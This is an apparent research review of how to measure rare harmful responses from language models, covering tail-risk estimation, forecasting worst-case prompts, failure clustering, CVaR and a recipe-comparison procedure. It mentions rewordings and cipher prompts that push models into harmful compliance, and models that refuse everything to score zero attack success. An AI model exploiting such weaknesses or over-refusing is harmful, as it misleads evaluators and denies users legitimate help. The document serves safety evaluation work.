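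*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* estimates how often a model responds harmfully by sampling from an altered copy that is more likely to comply. The estimates agreed with those from brute-force sampling but used 10 to 20 times fewer samples. However, the method requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn requests to models that don't reason before answering. The altered copy must also be able to produce every kind of harmful response the original can. If it almost never produces one kind, the estimate will usually be too low, and the samples won't show the error.

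*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get a guaranteed lower bound on how often a model responds harmfully to a prompt. The method searches for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them. Even if the search misses many harmful responses, the true failure rate can't be lower than this total, provided the judge labels the responses correctly. The method complements ordinary sampling, which gives an upper bound on the failure rate but a lower bound of zero when it finds no failures. If one model's lower bound is above another's upper bound, the team can be confident that the first model is worse on that prompt.

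Even an exact failure rate applies only to one wording of a request. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, a separate model wrote 25 plain rewordings of each of 309 requests, without trying to defeat any safeguards. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Llama-3.1-8B had an estimated failure rate of about one in eight million. For the worst of the 25 rewordings, the rate was 28%, and a user could easily type that wording by chance. A team that can draw 2,500 samples for a request will therefore probably learn more from 100 samples of each of 25 wordings than from 2,500 of one.

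### Forecasting failures at deployment scale

A test of 1,000 prompts will probably not include the one prompt in a million on which a model fails badly. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, predict such failures from the prompts that come closest to failing in the test. They estimate the probability p that each test prompt draws the unwanted behavior, and convert it to a score ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. They then rely on extreme-value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima such as record floods. Under fairly general conditions, the theory suggests that at high scores

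log(share of prompts that score above ψ) ≈ aψ + b.

Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test, then extend the line to prompts too rare to appear there. On this line, each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −log p for the worst prompt by the same factor. Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10^−6 and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10^−4, so the exponent shrinks by a third. If it shrinks by a third with each further tenfold increase, the worst prompt in 10,000 will have a p of about 10^−2.7, or 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 10^−1.8, or 1.7%.

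They tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the highest p among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the test sizes they tried, 72% were. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. An error of up to tenfold is acceptable in a warning but too large for choosing between two training recipes whose failure rates differ by a factor of two.

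In most of these tests, p was the probability of one particular harmful answer, which is quick to compute. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues instead sampled responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku. Their forecasts of whether the highest p would exceed 50% were right 75% of the time.

The method assumes that the line stays straight far beyond the test data, and that the test prompts come from the same distribution as deployment prompts. Attackers who adapt to the model break the second assumption. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) tested the forecast on toxic prompts from real chatbot users, counting an offensive first word as a failure. The forecast was too low for all eleven models.

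Rare kinds of prompt are one possible cause. If one prompt in 10,000 uses a cipher that makes the model fail, a test of 1,000 prompts has about a 90% chance of including none of them, while a million queries in deployment will include about 100. A line fitted to the scores on other prompts can't predict how the model will handle these.

Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that the shape of the tail depends on the model, so training can change it. A forecast could be accurate for one recipe and much too low for the other, which makes it risky to compare recipes by their forecasts alone. They propose training the model to make the forecast accurate. In a game where a model had to protect a password, this reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 and lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk did.

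### Where failures collect

Failures often cluster in a few prompts. *Safety and accuracy diverge across deployment conditions in clinical large language models* (Wind, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 34 models on 200 multiple-choice radiology questions. A radiologist had marked which wrong answers could plausibly lead to meaningful harm if a doctor acted on them. Without reference material, the models chose one of these high-risk answers 12.0% of the time, but on each of the 15 worst questions, between 53% and 97% of the models did. By the study's counts, those 15 questions (7.5% of the test) accounted for about 46% of the high-risk errors.

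Accuracy and safety also moved in different directions when Wind and colleagues compared a simple search for reference articles with a multi-step one. The multi-step search raised average accuracy from 76.0% to 78.1%, but high-risk errors rose from 9.6% to 10.3%, and harmful errors that a model consistently repeated when asked again rose from 5.7% to 8.0%. With only 200 questions, the first two differences could be chance, but the third is less likely to be.

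The average can also stay the same while most of the individual results change. The rate of these consistent harmful errors averaged 8.0% both without reference material and with the elaborate search, but with the search, 14 of the 34 models improved and 18 got worse. The study changed what the models could read rather than how developers trained them, but a comparison of training recipes can hide opposite changes too.

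Failures were similarly concentrated in Broadwater's tests, which took three samples per prompt, and a few prompts produced failures all three times. Even the worst of the four models, which failed about 32% of the time on average, had no failures on roughly two-thirds of its prompts. The ranking of the models changed when more samples were taken per prompt, and on some prompts the same model sometimes refused and sometimes complied.

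Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's ceiling, what it can do at its best, and hide its floor, what it does reliably. Their benchmark has 544 easy questions, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions form 136 families of four close variants, and each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers are correct, the chance that four of them, drawn at random, are all correct is

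C(c, 4) / C(6, 4),

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four answers from c. With five correct answers out of six, single-try accuracy is 83%, but this stricter score is only 5/15, or 33%. The score for a family is the product of its four scores, so it requires 16 correct answers in a row.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and in every family they got at least one of 16 answers right. But on average they got all 16 right in only 85.8% of families. Small differences between models also grew by this measure. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on single tries and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right.

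The failures in these results also cluster. If they fell at random, a model that is right 97% of the time would get all 16 answers right in only about 61% of families. The top five models did so in many more families. Among the 12 best models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one of the four questions. In one family, 15 of the 18 models tested failed the same variant but rarely failed the other three.

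About half of the shortfall from a perfect family score came from questions that a model got wrong all six times, and the rest came from questions it got wrong only sometimes. A team needs many different prompts to find the consistent failures and many samples per prompt to find the occasional ones. The benchmark doesn't test safety, and Kelly and colleagues chose questions that some model had already failed, so the rates don't apply to everyday use.

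### Comparing two training recipes

A team could use the following procedure to test whether a new training recipe is safer than an old one. The numbers suit a medium-sized test and can be increased when the stakes are higher.

1. Before training, write 200 critical prompts that cover ten types of harm, with several wordings of each request. Add 200 harmless look-alikes and a larger set of ordinary prompts.
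2. Train at least three copies of the starting model with each recipe, because results vary between runs.
3. Sample each critical prompt 300 times, at the temperature users will get, and each of the other prompts about 20 times.
4. Report failure rates separately for each type of harm and each level of severity.
5. Compare each prompt's failure rate before and after training.
6. Report CVaR beside the mean, and wrong refusals beside harmful responses.
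7. Repeat the comparison once on prompts that nobody used to build the recipes or to choose between them.

The team should choose the critical prompts by how serious a failure would be, not by whether the starting model failed them in a trial run. Prompts with unusually high failure rates in one run tend to have lower rates in the next by chance alone, so even useless training would appear to help. A set chosen by seriousness would fill the main gap in the studies of preference training, which report win rates on general instructions. Those rates hardly change when a model mishandles a few dangerous requests.

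Sampling each prompt 300 times gives 6,000 responses per type of harm from each trained copy. A standard test needs about 4,700 responses from each of the two models to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 1% to 0.5%, so 6,000 is enough for conclusions about the chosen prompts. Conclusions about new prompts also depend on how many different requests the set contains.

Repeated sampling would reveal changes that greedy tests can't detect. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026), for example, computes both a mean safety score and an attack success rate from greedy responses. Neither measure would change if the probability of a harmful opening rose from 1% to 45% while a safe opening remained the most likely.

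Studies that average a harmfulness score would be clearer if they separated the results by severity. *Safety Offset Learning* (2026) reports the mean on a scale from 1, a clear refusal, to 5, explicit harmful help. A model with 80 refusals and 20 responses that score 2 has a mean of 1.2, and so does a far more dangerous model with 95 refusals and five responses that score 5. The paper's other measure counts any response with a phrase such as "I'm sorry" as a refusal, even if harmful instructions follow, and counts a safe answer without such a phrase as a successful attack.

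Comparing the model's results on each prompt before and after training shows how many got worse. *Beyond Average Safety* (Entesari and Fazlyab, 2026) proves that a limit on average worsening can't prevent large regressions on some prompts. If the loss on safe responses may rise by at most 0.02 on average, it can still rise by more than 0.1 on 15% of the prompts. The paper therefore limits the share of prompts that worsen beyond a threshold, to 5% in its main experiments. But the critical prompts in the opening example are 1% of the set, so all ten could get much worse without breaking that limit. A team should set a separate limit for each group. It should also sample the starting model twice, because some prompts will look worse in the second run even though the model hasn't changed.

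CVaR needs similar care because it depends on α and on whether failures are weighted by severity. In the opening example, the average failure rate over the worst 1% of prompts rises from 2% to 5%, but over the worst 5% it falls from 2.0% to 1.8%. If the team first multiplies each failure rate by severity, with critical failures again counting 100 times as much, the CVaR at 5% becomes almost nine times as high as before. It is therefore worth reporting CVaR at several values of α, with and without severity weights.

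Luck can also make a tail appear where there is none. If 1,000 prompts all fail exactly 1% of the time and the team samples each one 20 times, about 17 prompts will show two or more failures. The measured CVaR at 1% will then be about 10%. To avoid this, the team can use half of each prompt's samples to pick the worst prompts and the other half to measure their failure rates.

Reports should list wrong refusals beside every safety result, because a model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. *Safety Offset Learning* measures only safety and makes no claim about usefulness. Kelly and colleagues count refusals of their harmless questions as failures, which lowered Claude Opus 5.5's score on whole families from 67.4% to 63.0%.

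A team can use fresh prompts to test whether an improvement extends beyond the cases it worked on, as Anthropic did with its held-out audits of training on near-copies. These prompts should come from whole families of requests that the team has held back. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* used 30% of its reworded requests to accurately forecast the risk on the other 70%. But it split them randomly, so different wordings of the same request could appear on both sides, which made the task easier than predicting the risk of new requests. Kelly and colleagues instead split their benchmark by family, publishing 28 families and keeping 108 private.

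Finally, before seeing any results, the team should decide how many critical failures would rule out a recipe. Otherwise, it may be tempted to explain away three or four bad responses when the average has improved a lot. The limit can't be stricter than the test can verify. Even if the test finds no failures in 6,000 responses for one type of harm, the true rate on those prompts could still be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.
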